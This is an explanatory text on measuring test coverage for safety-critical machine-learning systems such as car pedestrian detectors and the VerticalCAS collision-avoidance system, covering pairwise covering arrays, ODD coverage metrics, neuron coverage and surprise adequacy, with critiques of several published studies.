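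## How are combinations of conditions counted and covered?

Ten factors describing the car's surroundings, with four values each, give 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 cells, far more than anyone can stage on a test track. Testers therefore usually cover small combinations of values instead of whole cells. The ten factors form 45 pairs, each with 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of values, which makes 720 value pairs, such as "pedestrian, at night without street lamps". They also form 120 triples with 64 combinations each, which makes 7,680 value triples.

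A single test fixes a value for each of the ten factors, so it covers 45 pairs and 120 triples of values at once.

The share of all value combinations of any *t* factors that appear in at least one test is the *t*-way coverage:

*t*-way coverage = (valid *t*-way combinations that appear in the tests) / (all valid *t*-way combinations)

*Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) applies this measure to the data used to train and test learned systems. The word "valid" matters because some combinations can't occur. No car travels at over 100 km/h in stop-and-go traffic, for example. Leaving such exceptions aside, the ten-factor description gives these counts:

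| Factors combined (*t*) | Combinations to cover | Combinations in one test | Fewest tests possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 10 | 4 |
| 2 | 720 | 45 | at least 16 |
| 3 | 7,680 | 120 | at least 64 |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | 1 | 1,048,576 |

The last column starts from 4*ᵗ* because any *t* factors have 4*ᵗ* combinations of values, and each test can contain only one of them.

The four tests that cover all forty values have 100% one-way coverage. But they contain only 4 × 45 = 180 different pairs, so their pairwise coverage is 25%. Their three-way coverage is 6.25%. An assessor who sees "100% coverage" in a safety case therefore needs to know the value of *t*.

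### A pairwise array by hand

A covering array is a set of tests in which, for any *t* factors, every combination of their values appears at least once. A small one is easy to build. For example, tests might vary four factors with three values each: lighting (day, dusk, night), precipitation (none, rain, snow), road user (pedestrian, cyclist, car) and the test car's speed (slow, medium, fast). These factors give 81 combinations of all four values and 54 pairs of values from different factors.

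The table starts with all nine combinations of lighting and precipitation, one per row. The three daytime rows list the road users in the order pedestrian, cyclist, car. That order shifts by one place for dusk and by one more for night. Speeds are assigned the same way, except that their order shifts in the opposite direction.

| Test | Lighting | Precipitation | Road user | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
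| 1 | day | none | pedestrian | slow |
| 2 | day | rain | cyclist | medium |
| 3 | day | snow | car | fast |
| 4 | dusk | none | cyclist | fast |
| 5 | dusk | rain | car | slow |
| 6 | dusk | snow | pedestrian | medium |
| 7 | night | none | car | medium |
| 8 | night | rain | pedestrian | fast |
| 9 | night | snow | cyclist | slow |

The shifts ensure that each road user and each speed appears once with each lighting condition and once with each kind of precipitation. Because the road user and speed columns shift in opposite directions, each road user also appears once with each speed. The nine tests contain six pairs each and cover all 54 pairs exactly once.

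The nine tests cover only 36 of the 108 triples. No test has a pedestrian at night in snow, although each pair of these conditions appears in at least one test. A detector that fails only when all three occur together would pass all nine tests.

### Why adding factors costs so little

A fifth three-valued factor would require more than nine tests, but the number needed grows slowly as factors are added. A simple argument with random tests shows why.

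If each factor has four values and a tester picks every value at random, a given pair of values appears in any one test with probability 1/16, so *N* tests all miss it with probability (15/16)*ᴺ*. With ten factors, the expected number of missing pairs is 720 × (15/16)*ᴺ*. This average first drops below one at *N* = 102, so some set of 102 tests must cover every pair. If every set missed at least one pair, the average would be at least one.

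| Factors | Cells | Value pairs | Tests that are certainly enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 10⁶ | 720 | 102 |
| 20 | about 10¹² | 3,040 | 125 |
| 40 | about 10²⁴ | 12,480 | 147 |

Each doubling of the number of factors multiplies the number of pairs by about four, and about 22 extra tests reduce (15/16)*ᴺ* by the same factor. The number of tests needed therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of factors, while the number of cells grows exponentially. These test counts are generous upper limits, and software that searches for good arrays can find ones with far fewer tests.

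The number of tests grows quickly with the other two quantities, the number of values per factor (*v*) and the number of factors in each combination (*t*). Covering every combination takes at least *vᵗ* tests. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) gives the example of a device with 20 inputs and ten values per input, which has 10²⁰ possible settings. One tool covers all pairs of values in 180 tests, but covering every combination of values for any four inputs may take about 20,000.

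### Do failures involve only a few conditions?

Pairwise testing makes sense if most failures need only one or two conditions to come together. Kuhn and colleagues looked for evidence of this in real software. They analysed 329 error reports from a large NASA system for scientific data and compared them with earlier studies of other software:

- In recalls of medical devices, 109 reports had enough detail to count the conditions behind the failure. Testing all pairs could have detected 97% of the flaws, and the most complex failure needed four conditions.
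- In an early web browser and web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of documented failures, and none needed more than six.
- In the planning software of a NASA spacecraft, pairwise tests found over 80% of the bugs that affected the plans themselves, but only about half of those in the engine and the interfaces.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), where Kuhn worked, calls this pattern the interaction rule. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* states that all or nearly all failures involve one to six factors, and that testing only pairs is not enough. It recommends covering combinations of four to six factors for strong assurance. If no failure needs more than *t* conditions, a *t*-way covering array is in a sense as good as exhaustive testing.

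Kuhn and colleagues' conclusion depends heavily on that "if". The studies could count only failures that someone had noticed and described, and a failure that needs eight conditions is hard to notice. Kuhn and colleagues also limit their conclusion to software whose variables take a small set of discrete values and that doesn't depend on complex sequences of events. A camera image fails the first requirement and, in a moving car, the second as well. For continuous variables, they suggest dividing the range into classes and assuming that the software treats every value in a class alike. With a neural network, nobody can check that assumption by reading the code.

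There is also reason to doubt that networks follow the rule. A program's conditions usually involve only a few variables, so its bugs tend to as well, whereas a trained network combines thousands of pixel values.

### A direct test on vision-language models

In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) tested the idea on four models that answer questions about photographs. They degraded each photograph in five ways, such as blur or noise, at four strengths. They did the same to the typed question, for instance by swapping letters for neighbouring keys. This gave 20 altered images, 20 altered questions and 400 combinations of the two per item. They ran all of these for 1,500 items and collected 2.6 million answers in total.

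Testing conditions one at a time missed many failures. Two Qwen models answered wrongly under at least one combination for 26–29% of the questions they had answered correctly in the original form and in all 40 single tests. For example, one model gave the right answer, "black", when either the photograph was slightly blurred or the question contained a few misread characters, but answered "brown" with both changes together.

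Wan and Wang then compared methods for choosing 25 of the 400 combinations. The table shows the share of vulnerable questions that each method found in the two Qwen models.

| How the 25 tests were chosen | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 43% | 44% |
| Pairwise covering array (average of 64 arrays) | 53% | 57% |
| Strongest degradations first | 65% | 68% |
| Combinations on which other models had failed | 80% | 80% |

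The covering arrays did better than chance but missed more than two-fifths of the vulnerable questions. Even the best of the 64 arrays found fewer than testing the strongest degradations first. All 64 arrays had complete pairwise coverage, so these misses could not be detected from the coverage percentage.

The result depends partly on how Wan and Wang defined their four factors: the type and strength of the image change, and the type and strength of the text change. With these factors, the black-and-brown failure is a four-way combination, which a pairwise array finds only by luck. If the factors were instead image version and text version, with 20 values each, the same failure would be a pair, but the pairwise array would need all 400 tests. Readers can tell little about the strength of a "pairwise" test set until they know what its factors are.

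The tests used everyday photographs and small models, with up to 8 billion parameters, so the percentages don't apply to a car. Another model graded most of the answers. Re-running the Qwen models' failures reproduced about 90% of them, so the pattern is unlikely to be due to chance.

*TestifAI* (Arif, Botoeva and Hartung, 2026) reports more encouraging results from using tests with fewer changes to predict the effect of several. Its five tasks included reading traffic signs and detecting objects in street scenes. Three kinds of change at six levels each, including "none", give 216 combinations. The team tested the 91 with no more than two changes and trained a statistical model on the results to predict a network's accuracy on the other 125. Across all 216 combinations, over 90% of the prediction errors were within 10 percentage points, and the error for groups of combinations was usually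 much smaller. Where all three changes were severe, however, the predicted average was off by as much as 11 points.

An error of that size would be too large for checking a requirement like SMIRK's 93% accuracy. The bigger limitation is that Arif and colleagues predict averages, and an accurate average can still hide which inputs fail. In Wan and Wang's study, the Qwen questions that had passed every single-condition test failed fewer than 0.6% of the combined tests, but more than a quarter of those questions had at least one failure. Tests of small combinations seem to predict a network's average accuracy fairly well but its individual mistakes poorly. For a safety case, a pairwise array is best treated as a minimum, with further tests aimed at severe conditions and at combinations that have caused problems before.

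### From a list of factors to a set of images

Pairwise coverage is only a minimum, but even that is hard to reach by collecting data without a plan. In *Leveraging combinatorial testing for safety-critical computer vision datasets* (2020), Gladisch, Heinzemann and colleagues developed a way to plan test images at Bosch, the car parts supplier.

The example is a child crossing against the lights at a junction in front of a car. Experts first build a domain model, which is a table of factors and their possible values. The model here has ten factors: the time of day, haze, street condition, sky, rain, reflections, shadows, and the road user's type, pose and contrast with the background. These give 11,520 combinations of values, or cells. The experts then add constraints. For example, requiring a wet or icy street to have reflections removes 2,304 cells and leaves 9,216.

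The open-source tool PICT generates covering arrays that respect the model's constraints. For this model, it covered all 321 valid pairs with 21 tests.

| Factors combined (*t*) | Tests generated by PICT |
|---|---|
| 2 | 21 |
| 3 | 73 |
| 4 | 210 |
| 5 | 544 |
| 6 | 1,224 |

Each test is a description, such as "day, dry, cloudy, no rain, child, high contrast", so someone still has to produce a matching image in a simulator or send a camera team to find one.

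Random selection was much less efficient. On average, 21 random tests missed about 28 pairs, and 50 tests still missed about three. Covering every pair usually took 100 tests. Random selection resembles driving a car around and recording whatever it meets, but real driving covers pairs even less efficiently because rare values turn up far less often than common ones.

PICT can also start from existing tests, which is useful when a new factor is added late in a project. The team's eight existing scenarios covered 54.5% of the pairs, and PICT added 15 more to cover the rest. In a larger model of roads and lanes, with 1.8 × 10¹² cells, 420 tests covered every pair. The team then added road friction with four values. When PICT started from scratch, it again produced 420 tests, because it could vary the friction across tests that were needed anyway. When the team kept the old tests, which all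 had normal friction, 63 more were needed.

Gladisch and colleagues also measured coverage in existing collections of street images. For Cityscapes, a public collection, they used 34 factors, each recording whether an image contains a certain class of object. Thirteen well-chosen images could cover all 2,244 pairs of factor values, but the 2,307 training images in their analysis covered only 89.8%. Most of the missing pairs were harmless because they involved labels that have the same value in every image, such as the one for the camera car itself. But the validation images, used to check a network during development, contained no tunnels, which is a real gap if the car has to drive through tunnels.

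The method guarantees that every valid pair in the domain model appears in at least one test description. The study did not check whether the tests expose more failures in a network than other images would.

### Cutting 55 million states to 76,416

The constraint about reflections on wet streets removes combinations that the experts believe can't occur. A bolder approach is to remove combinations that can occur but seem not to matter for safety. DLR's method for meeting EASA's demand for completeness removes both kinds of combination (Stefani, Christensen et al., 2026, *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*).

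They apply it to VerticalCAS, a system under development that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft, the intruder, comes too close. Five variables describe an encounter:

| Variable | Range | Intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Relative altitude of the intruder | −1,500 to 1,500 ft | 100 |
| Own vertical rate | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 |
| Intruder's vertical rate | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 |
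| Time to closest approach | 0 to 60 s | 60 |
| Previous advisory | nine possible values | 9 |

The method has five steps:

1. Grouping merges related variables, such as the type and intensity of precipitation. The team skipped this step because five variables are few enough.
2. Dependency analysis looks for variables that constrain each other. Engineers can derive some of these relationships from physics and have to estimate others from data.
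3. Constraints use those relationships to remove combinations that are impossible or not critical.
4. Binning divides each remaining variable into intervals, which should be finer where small differences matter more for safety. The team used equal intervals for simplicity.
5. The coverage test checks whether each remaining cell contains at least one data point. Only 100% counts as sufficient, and the output includes a list of empty cells that engineers can turn into new tests.

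The interval counts in the table multiply to 55,296,000 states. The team then reduced the previous advisory and the intruder's vertical rate to a single interval each, which left 100 × 32 × 60 = 192,000 states.

Next came two constraints. One removes encounters in which the aircraft are too far apart vertically to meet in the time left. A near collision here means passing within 100 ft vertically, and the team assumes that the intruder flies level, so only the aircraft with VerticalCAS can close the gap, at 3,200 ft/min (53.3 ft/s) at most. With *τ* seconds to go, the largest altitude difference that still matters is

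*h*max(*τ*) = min(1,500 ft, 100 ft + 53.3 ft/s × *τ*)

At 10 seconds the limit is 633 ft, and from about 26 seconds onward the full 1,500 ft is allowed. The other constraint removes diverging encounters, in which the aircraft is below the intruder and descending, or above it and climbing. The two constraints together leave 76,416 of the 192,000 cells. By the formula, the altitude limit removes about a fifth of the cells, and the constraint on diverging encounters then removes half of the rest.

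The team checked this space against 1.97 million rows of data from earlier work. Before the constraints were applied, the data covered 6,455 of 192,000 cells, or 3.36%. Afterwards, it covered 2,001 of 76,416, or 2.62%. The percentage fell because the constraints removed about 69% of the covered cells but only 60% of all cells. Nobody had designed the earlier tests for coverage, so a low figure is unsurprising, but it shows that a large number of rows can cover very little of the space. On average, about 300 rows fell into each covered cell, while 74,415 relevant cells had none.

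### Were the removed cells safe to remove?

Stefani and colleagues call the reduction conservative and claim that it discards no safety-relevant combination. That claim is hard to accept, first because of the diverging encounters.

Suppose the aircraft is 30 ft below the intruder and descending at 200 ft/min, with five seconds to closest approach. It descends 17 ft in that time and passes 47 ft below the intruder. This is a near collision by the paper's threshold of 100 ft, but the constraint removes the state because the gap is growing.

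An aircraft can also reverse its climb or descent. Suppose an aircraft is 200 ft below the intruder and descending at 600 ft/min, 25 seconds before the closest approach. If it keeps descending, it passes 450 ft below. If it instead starts climbing at 750 ft/min after five seconds, it reaches the intruder's altitude at the closest approach, ignoring the time it takes to change direction. The pilot might do this for many reasons, including a wrong advisory from VerticalCAS. A collision-avoidance system that can make a safe encounter dangerous needs to be tested in safe encounters too.

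The two constraints are also hard to reconcile, because the altitude limit allows for an aircraft changing to its maximum vertical rate, whatever it is doing now, while the rule about diverging encounters assumes that it keeps going in its current direction.

In the larger cut, from 55 million states to 192,000, the team drops the previous advisory because it helps to keep the advice consistent and doesn't describe the positions of the aircraft. But the right advice may depend on it. A pilot who has just been told to climb may need a different instruction from one who has had no advice, even with both aircraft in the same place. If the system wrongly switches from "climb" to "descend" in such a case, a tester who treats all nine previous advisories as one may never see it. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), also at DLR, keep the previous advisory as a separate dimension in a related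 study, *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*.

Fixing the intruder's vertical rate is reasonable only if intruders always fly level, but the original range lets them climb or descend at up to 3,200 ft/min. The altitude limit depends on the same assumption. For example, the formula rules out a conflict when the aircraft are 1,000 ft apart vertically with 10 seconds to go, but they can close 1,067 ft in that time if each moves towards the other at 3,200 ft/min. Stefani and colleagues note that the limit for a manoeuvring intruder has to use the sum of both vertical rates, but their count of 76,416 is not based on that limit.

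The claim therefore holds only for a narrower set of encounters than the ODD in the table, and even within that set it fails for diverging near collisions. This greatly affects the reported coverage. If the intruder flew level in every row of data, the 6,455 covered cells correspond to at most 6,455 × 9 = 58,095 of the original 55,296,000 states, or about 0.1%.

The paper describes the study as a proof of concept and says that covering a cell does not show that the system behaves correctly there. Its method also allows less critical regions to be tested more sparsely instead of excluded, which would have suited diverging encounters better. Because the paper lists its cuts and the reasons for them, an outsider can check each one, as a safety case should allow.

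### Do recorded drives cover the ODD?

There is no simple formula for which encounters matter in road traffic, so many developers take their scenarios from recordings of real driving. They then need to check whether the scenarios cover the ODD and whether they cover everything relevant in the recordings, since software that extracts scenarios may overlook some. De Gelder and colleagues, at the Dutch research organisation TNO, propose one metric for coverage of the ODD and three for coverage of the recordings.

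For the ODD, they sort scenarios into categories, such as "cut-in in front of the vehicle", and label each one with tags, such as "truck" or "changing lane left". Let *N*(*L*, *C*) be the number of scenarios in category *C* that have tag *L*. With a target of *n* scenarios for every combination of tag and category, the tag-based coverage is

Coverage(*n*) = Σ min(*n*, *N*(*L*, *C*)) / (*n* × number of tags × number of categories)

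where the sum runs over all tags and categories. The minimum stops a surplus in one combination from hiding a shortage in another. A thousand cut-ins by cars can't make up for a lack of cut-ins by trucks.

The other three metrics concern the recordings:

- Time-based coverage is the share of recorded moments that belong to at least one scenario.
- Actor-based coverage is the share of relevant road users, such as all vehicles within 50 m, that take part in at least one scenario.
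- Actor-over-time coverage also considers whether those road users are part of a scenario for the whole time they are relevant.

The team tried the metrics on HighD, a collection of vehicle movements that drones filmed at six places on German motorways. It contains more than 40,000 km of driving. The team extracted over 200,000 scenarios using 10 categories and 18 tags. Each of the 180 combinations of tag and category had at least 10 scenarios, so tag-based coverage was 100% for *n* = 10. Going by the published counts, it was about 97% for *n* = 100, mostly because there were too few of certain lane changes.

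The time-based coverage was only about 75%. The rest of the time, either there was no other vehicle or none was doing anything that matched one of the ten categories. Adding a "no leading vehicle" category would bring coverage to 100%.

That jump shows how easily the choice of categories changes the score. De Gelder and colleagues give a more extreme example with only two categories, "driving on a motorway" and "driving elsewhere". Every moment is then covered from the start, even if the scenarios leave out the path of a car that matters. Software that detects scenarios where there are none can also produce a high score.

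Like pairwise testing, the tag-based metric can miss combinations of three conditions, because it combines each tag with each category but not the tags with one another. A set of scenarios could reach 100% with cut-ins by trucks and cut-ins by much slower vehicles, but no cut-in by a much slower truck. None of the 18 tags describes weather or light, so the full score for HighD is not evidence that the recordings include rain or darkness.

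### The factor nobody listed

The main objection to every measure in this section is that coverage is relative to the factors someone chose. The list of factors determines both what counts as covered and what there is to cover, so no percentage can show that a factor is missing.

If the ten factors leave out clothing, a manufacturer could test all 1,048,576 cells with a dummy in a black shirt and report 100% coverage at every value of *t*. Adding clothing as an eleventh factor with four values creates 160 new pairs, and the existing tests cover only the 40 with black clothing. Without any change to the tests or the car, pairwise coverage drops from 100% to 760 of 880 pairs, or 86%, and coverage of whole cells drops to 25%.

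Omitting a factor does less harm if it varied in the tests anyway. Gladisch and colleagues assigned random friction values to their 420 existing road tests and found that the tests usually already covered every pair involving friction. Recordings from public roads likewise include people in all sorts of clothes, whether or not anyone labels the clothing. The problem is worst for staged and simulated tests, where the same dummy or digital pedestrian may appear thousands of times.

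One reply is that engineers should derive the operating conditions from data instead of relying on a list that experts wrote in advance. Christensen and colleagues have developed a way to do this. They treat every recorded state of the system as a point in space and place a smooth bump around it, which has a height of 1 at the point and fades with distance. If *αᵢ*(*x*) is the height of bump *i* at a new state *x*, they combine the bumps as

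*α*(*x*) = 1 − (1 − *α*₁(*x*)) × (1 − *α*₂(*x*)) × … × (1 − *α*ₙ(*x*))

The state belongs to the ODD if *α*(*x*) reaches a threshold. The team uses held-out data to set the threshold so that it wrongly excludes at most a chosen share of valid states, as long as future states resemble the recorded ones.

This method improves on separate ranges for each variable because it follows the combinations that occur, including relationships that no expert wrote down, and leaves out the gaps between them. The team tested it on 622,110 recorded states of the vertical collision-avoidance system, whose true ODD is known. More than 99% of the new states that the method accepted belonged to that ODD. But it recognised only about 60% of the test states that did belong, because no recorded state was close to the others.

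As Christensen and colleagues acknowledge, the method excludes valid conditions that are absent from the data and keeps unsafe ones that are present. If a car never recorded snow, its ODD won't include snow, and tests drawn from the same recordings may cover that ODD completely. This is acceptable if the manufacturer keeps the car off snowy roads, but misleading if the car is sold for year-round use.

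The method also does not find missing factors. It identifies which values and combinations occur among the recorded variables, but people chose which variables to record. If the log has no column for clothing, the derived ODD has no dimension for it. Data can still help to expose such gaps in other ways. The quarter of HighD that matched no category led de Gelder and colleagues to a situation they had left out, and crash tests with differently dressed dummies showed that clothing belongs on the list.

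## Does a covered condition show that the network works there?

A covered cell shows only that at least one test took place in those conditions. The network can pass that test and fail another in the same cell, because a cell fixes only what its description mentions. A two-megapixel colour camera produces about six million numbers per image, while the ten-factor description specifies only ten facts about the situation. It leaves out, for example, the pedestrian's build, the wall behind them and the sensor noise.

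Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, show how much a network's performance can differ between images with the same labels. They trained a network to mark railway track and other objects in images from the front of trains and trams. The images covered 712 of 714 pairs of labels, or 99.7%. For each type of object, they divided the area where the network's marking and the true outline overlap by the total area the two cover together, then averaged the results to get a score. When they added random noise to the test images, the score fell from about 58% to 5%. Pairwise coverage stayed at 99.7% because noise changes none of the labels.

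The noise was artificial and the network was small, so the size of the drop doesn't carry over to a real train. The team could add noise to its list of factors, but each new cell would still contain images that differ in ways nobody listed.

### How a test can run a fault and miss it

In 1992 the software researcher Jeffrey Voas described three events that must happen in sequence for a test to reveal a fault. The test must execute the faulty code, the fault must corrupt the program's state (some stored value comes out wrong), and the wrong value must reach the output.

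The imaginary brake controller with `and` typed in place of `or` is small enough to check completely. It has eight possible inputs.

| Link in the chain | Inputs, out of 8 |
|---|---|
| The faulty condition runs | 8 |
| "Pedestrian or cyclist" gets the wrong value | 4 |
| The car makes the wrong braking decision | 2 |

The stored value is wrong only if exactly one of the two road users is present, and the error affects the output only if the gap is closing. A tester who picks inputs at random therefore runs the faulty code in every test but sees the error in one test out of four.

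Almost every test of a neural network exercises the faults left by training, because those faults are in the weights and every image passes through the same layers. But the faults distort the result for only some images, and only some of those distortions change the answer. Suppose a detector reports a pedestrian whenever its confidence exceeds 0.5. Reflective strips might lower the confidence from 0.9 to 0.6, and the test would still pass. A slightly darker wall behind the same pedestrian might lower it to 0.4, and the detector would miss the pedestrian. Both images can belong to the same coverage cell, which is a good reason to record the confidence in every test as well as whether the test passed.

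In a test of the whole vehicle, a detector error must pass through more components before it affects the result. SMIRK's requirements allow one missed detection in five consecutive images, so the car may brake in time even if its detector fails on one of them. A test-track run without failures is therefore weaker evidence about the detector than about the car.

Voas's chain only partly fits a neural network. A programmer can work out what value a program should have stored, but nobody knows what a particular neuron should output for a picture of a cyclist. Coverage measures inside the network can therefore show which values occurred, but not whether they were correct.

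### Counting neurons

*DeepXplore* (2017), by Pei and colleagues, introduced the first of these measures, neuron coverage:

neuron coverage = (neurons whose output exceeds a threshold *t* in at least one test) / (all neurons)

*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) treats neuron coverage as the counterpart of statement coverage. Other researchers soon refined it, and *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) defines four refinements. The table applies these to a single neuron whose output ranged from 0 to 10 on the training data. In four tests, the neuron outputs 1, 1.5, 9 and 12.

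| Measure | What it counts | This neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, *t* = 0.25 | Neurons that exceed the threshold at least once | Covered |
| *k*-multisection coverage, *k* = 5 | Equal sections of each neuron's training range that the tests reach | 2 of 5 |
| Boundary coverage | Regions below and above the training range | 1 of 2 |
| Strong activation coverage | Regions above the training range only | 1 of 1 |
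| Top-*k* coverage | Neurons that are among the *k* most active in their layer at least once | Depends on the rest of the layer |

Another family of metrics, modelled on MC/DC, is based on pairs of neurons in neighbouring layers. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) describes one version, which counts the pairs in which a change in the first neuron's sign independently affects the sign of the second. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) provides a tool that computes both families.

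All of these measures need access to the network's internal values, and those that use a training range need the training data too. A car maker that buys a sealed camera unit from a supplier may have neither.

The original argument for neuron coverage was that, unlike code coverage, it is not trivial to complete. In *DeepXplore*, a standard set of 10,000 handwritten digits reached only 58%, 76% and 84% coverage in three networks. But *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs reached close to 100%, and notes that unusual behaviour can still appear at that level of coverage. Both findings may be right, since the score depends on the network and the activation threshold. This dependence makes it hard to set a coverage target that means the same thing for two suppliers.

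### Does neuron coverage find failures?

*Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reviews 89 papers on the subject and summarises 19 experimental studies. In 2019 Li and colleagues found no significant correlation between neuron-based coverage and the error rate on natural images. Tools that aimed for high coverage found errors, but largely because they altered images in ways meant to fool the network. In 2020 Harel-Canada and colleagues asked whether neuron coverage is a meaningful goal, and found that pursuing it could make the test images less natural and bias the network's answers towards a few classes. In some cases, higher coverage was associated with finding fewer faults.

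Those two studies are old, but later work has not supported the measure either. Guo and colleagues report a 2024 comparison by Yan and colleagues, who kept the size of the test set fixed and varied the share of adversarial images, which carry small changes designed to cause errors. Neuron-based coverage did not rise with that share, but it did rise with the number of classes in the test set, at least while there were few of them, so it measures some kind of variety. A 2025 study by Zhou and colleagues found correlations between some coverage measures and failures, but they were not consistent across data sets and test-set sizes.

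There is less evidence on systems that make decisions. *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* (2025) reports that high neuron coverage did not go with high scores in two networks that learned to drive a car up a hill in a simple game. That task is much simpler than driving through a junction, but the result gives no reason to expect neuron coverage to work better for planners. Most of the research concerns small image classifiers. LeNet, a network from the 1990s that reads digits, appears in 50 of the 89 papers, while large language models are almost untested in this respect.

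Defenders of the general idea reply that the early measures were crude, because they cut continuous outputs at arbitrary thresholds and treated neurons as independent. In 2023 Yuan and colleagues proposed a replacement called NLC that avoids both. For a layer with *m* neurons,

NLC = (1/*m*²) × Σ |cov(*i*, *j*)|

where cov(*i*, *j*) is the covariance of neurons *i* and *j*, which measures how far their outputs vary together, and the sum runs over all pairs, including each neuron with itself. The total for the network adds up the layers.

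Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, object that NLC is not a coverage measure. For a single neuron, NLC is the variance of its outputs. Two tests that produce +10 and −10 give a score of 100, and adding two more that produce +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, so extra testing can reduce coverage. Yuan and colleagues avoid this by ignoring any test that lowers the score, but this makes the score depend on the order of the tests. It is 62.5 if the ±5 tests come first, because all four then count, but 100 if they come last. On real networks, shuffling the same images changed the score by up to 10.4%. NLC also has no maximum, so a team can't know when to stop testing.

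Kim and colleagues have an interest in the result, since two of them helped develop a rival measure, surprise adequacy. But anyone can check the arithmetic, and an assessor would struggle to use a score that changes when someone re-sorts the files.

An experiment by Kim and colleagues also fits Voas's chain well. They planted faults in copies of a network and compared the original images with slightly altered ones. The originals exposed 44 of 101 faulty copies and the altered images exposed 46. The difference is tiny, but the altered images did no worse, although Yuan and colleagues had assumed that adversarial changes too weak to alter the network's answer make a poor test set. This is likely because the altered images sit closer to the point where the network changes its answer, so a smaller internal error is enough to reach the output.

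Kim and colleagues also defend coverage by arguing that it should not be equated with the power to find faults. A test set made up entirely of odd cases may find many faults and cover little. This is a fair point, and it applies equally to cells and covering arrays. But it means that a high score can show that testing was broad, not that few failures remain, which would be the most useful evidence for a safety case.

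### Measuring how unfamiliar an input is

Surprise adequacy compares a test image with the training data, as the network represents them. One version uses the ratio

surprise = *a* / *b*

where *a* is the distance from the test image to the nearest training image of the class the network has chosen, and *b* is the distance from that training image to the nearest one of any other class. Both are distances between neuron activations, not between pixels. If the network calls something a pedestrian and the ratio is close to zero, it has seen a very similar pedestrian before. A ratio above one means that the new image is further from the known pedestrians than the closest of them is from, say, a lamp post.

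Each ratio describes a single image, so testers get a coverage figure by dividing the range of surprise into intervals and counting how many the tests reach. The method needs the same access as the neuron measures, including access to the training data.

Surprise coverage has a better record, though a mixed one. In the comparison by Yan and colleagues, it rose with the share of adversarial images, and another 2024 study that Guo and colleagues review found it a better guide to errors on natural images than neuron-based measures. When that study used surprise to decide which images to label first, it found errors sooner than with measures of the network's uncertainty. Uncertainty had done better in two earlier comparisons, from 2021 and 2022, and it takes less computation because it needs only the network's output. Surprise is probably most useful for choosing the next few hundred images from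 a cell that already has thousands. A low surprise score doesn't show that the network handles an image correctly, since it may have learned the wrong thing from similar training images.

### Covering features instead of neurons

In 2023, Dola, Dwyer and Soffa proposed another approach, input distribution coverage, which looks for structure in the images. They train an autoencoder, a second network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers and rebuilds the image from them. Each number serves as a factor, and testers measure *t*-way coverage over these factors as they would over lighting and weather. The method requires a large collection of typical images but no access to the network under test.

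Kim and colleagues report that the measure correlates strongly with fault detection. It could also be used to subdivide a single cell. If the autoencoder gives similar numbers for all the images of pedestrians at night, the cell has little variety, however many images it contains. But the numbers aren't labelled with what they represent, so an assessor couldn't interpret a gap such as "the seventh number is never above 2.1".

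Covering a cell in feature space also does not show that the network works on every input in that cell. Kim and colleagues tried a related method that sorts images into clusters by their features. It divided a standard test set of 10,000 photographs into 40 clusters, so 40 photographs, one from each cluster, gave the same coverage score as the whole set. The network may well get some of the other 9,960 wrong.

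### Mapping scenarios by whether the car failed

Neelofar and Aleti (2024), in *Towards Reliable AI*, measure adequacy for whole vehicles in simulation. Their method, TISA (test suite instance space adequacy), needs a description of each scenario and its result, but nothing from inside the car. It first searches for the scenario features that best predict whether the car fails, such as its speed or the number of turns in the road. It then projects all scenarios onto a flat map on which those features, and the failures, change as steadily as possible from one side to the other. Three figures come from the map:

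- the area that all the scenarios occupy;
- the area in which failures predominate;
- coverage, which is the first area as a percentage of the area that feasible scenarios could occupy.

Neelofar and Aleti estimate the feasible area from the upper and lower limits of each feature, and exclude combinations that are unlikely given the correlations in the data.

The method was tested on 28,964 scenarios for Baidu's Apollo driving system and 5,639 for a lane-keeping system. About 45% of the scenarios in each collection ended in failure, which meant a collision, an unsafe distance or leaving the lane. The evaluation used 30 samples of 2,500 scenarios from each collection, with between 5% and 75% failures, to check which measures rose with the number of failures. The failure area correlated strongly with the number of failures in both collections. The total area hardly correlated with it, and the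 correlation for coverage was moderate and not statistically significant.

The strong result is less impressive than it looks because the failure area is calculated from the failures, so samples with more failing scenarios will tend to fill more of the map. If a car passes every test, the failure area is zero however thorough the tests were, so it can't show whether the manufacturer has tested enough, which is what the manufacturer wants to know at that point. The map is more useful earlier, while tests are still finding failures. It can distinguish a hundred failures with one cause from a hundred scattered over different situations, and its empty regions next to known failures are good places for new tests.

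### Separate test sets for separate questions

None of these measures predicts failures well enough to replace the others, so Sahu and Carlan combine several. Engineers choose a measure, add images until they reach its target, and check whether the network does worse on the new images. If it does, they have found a weakness. They then repeat the process with a measure aimed at a different kind of weakness.

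The team tried this on a network that recognises stop signs, using a public collection of German traffic signs. The weather conditions in the collection did not include snow.

| Test images | What they probe | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | Ordinary performance | Missed 3.3% of stop signs |
| Photographs with artificial snow | A missing weather condition | Missed 32.6% |
| Photographs with adversarial noise | Sensitivity to small, targeted changes | Mistook 25.8% for stop signs |
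| Synthetic images that complete the pairwise coverage of neuron activations | Internal patterns that no photograph had triggered | Missed 98.3% |

In the railway study, the labels did not include fog. Adding artificial fog lowered the score from 58% to 44%.

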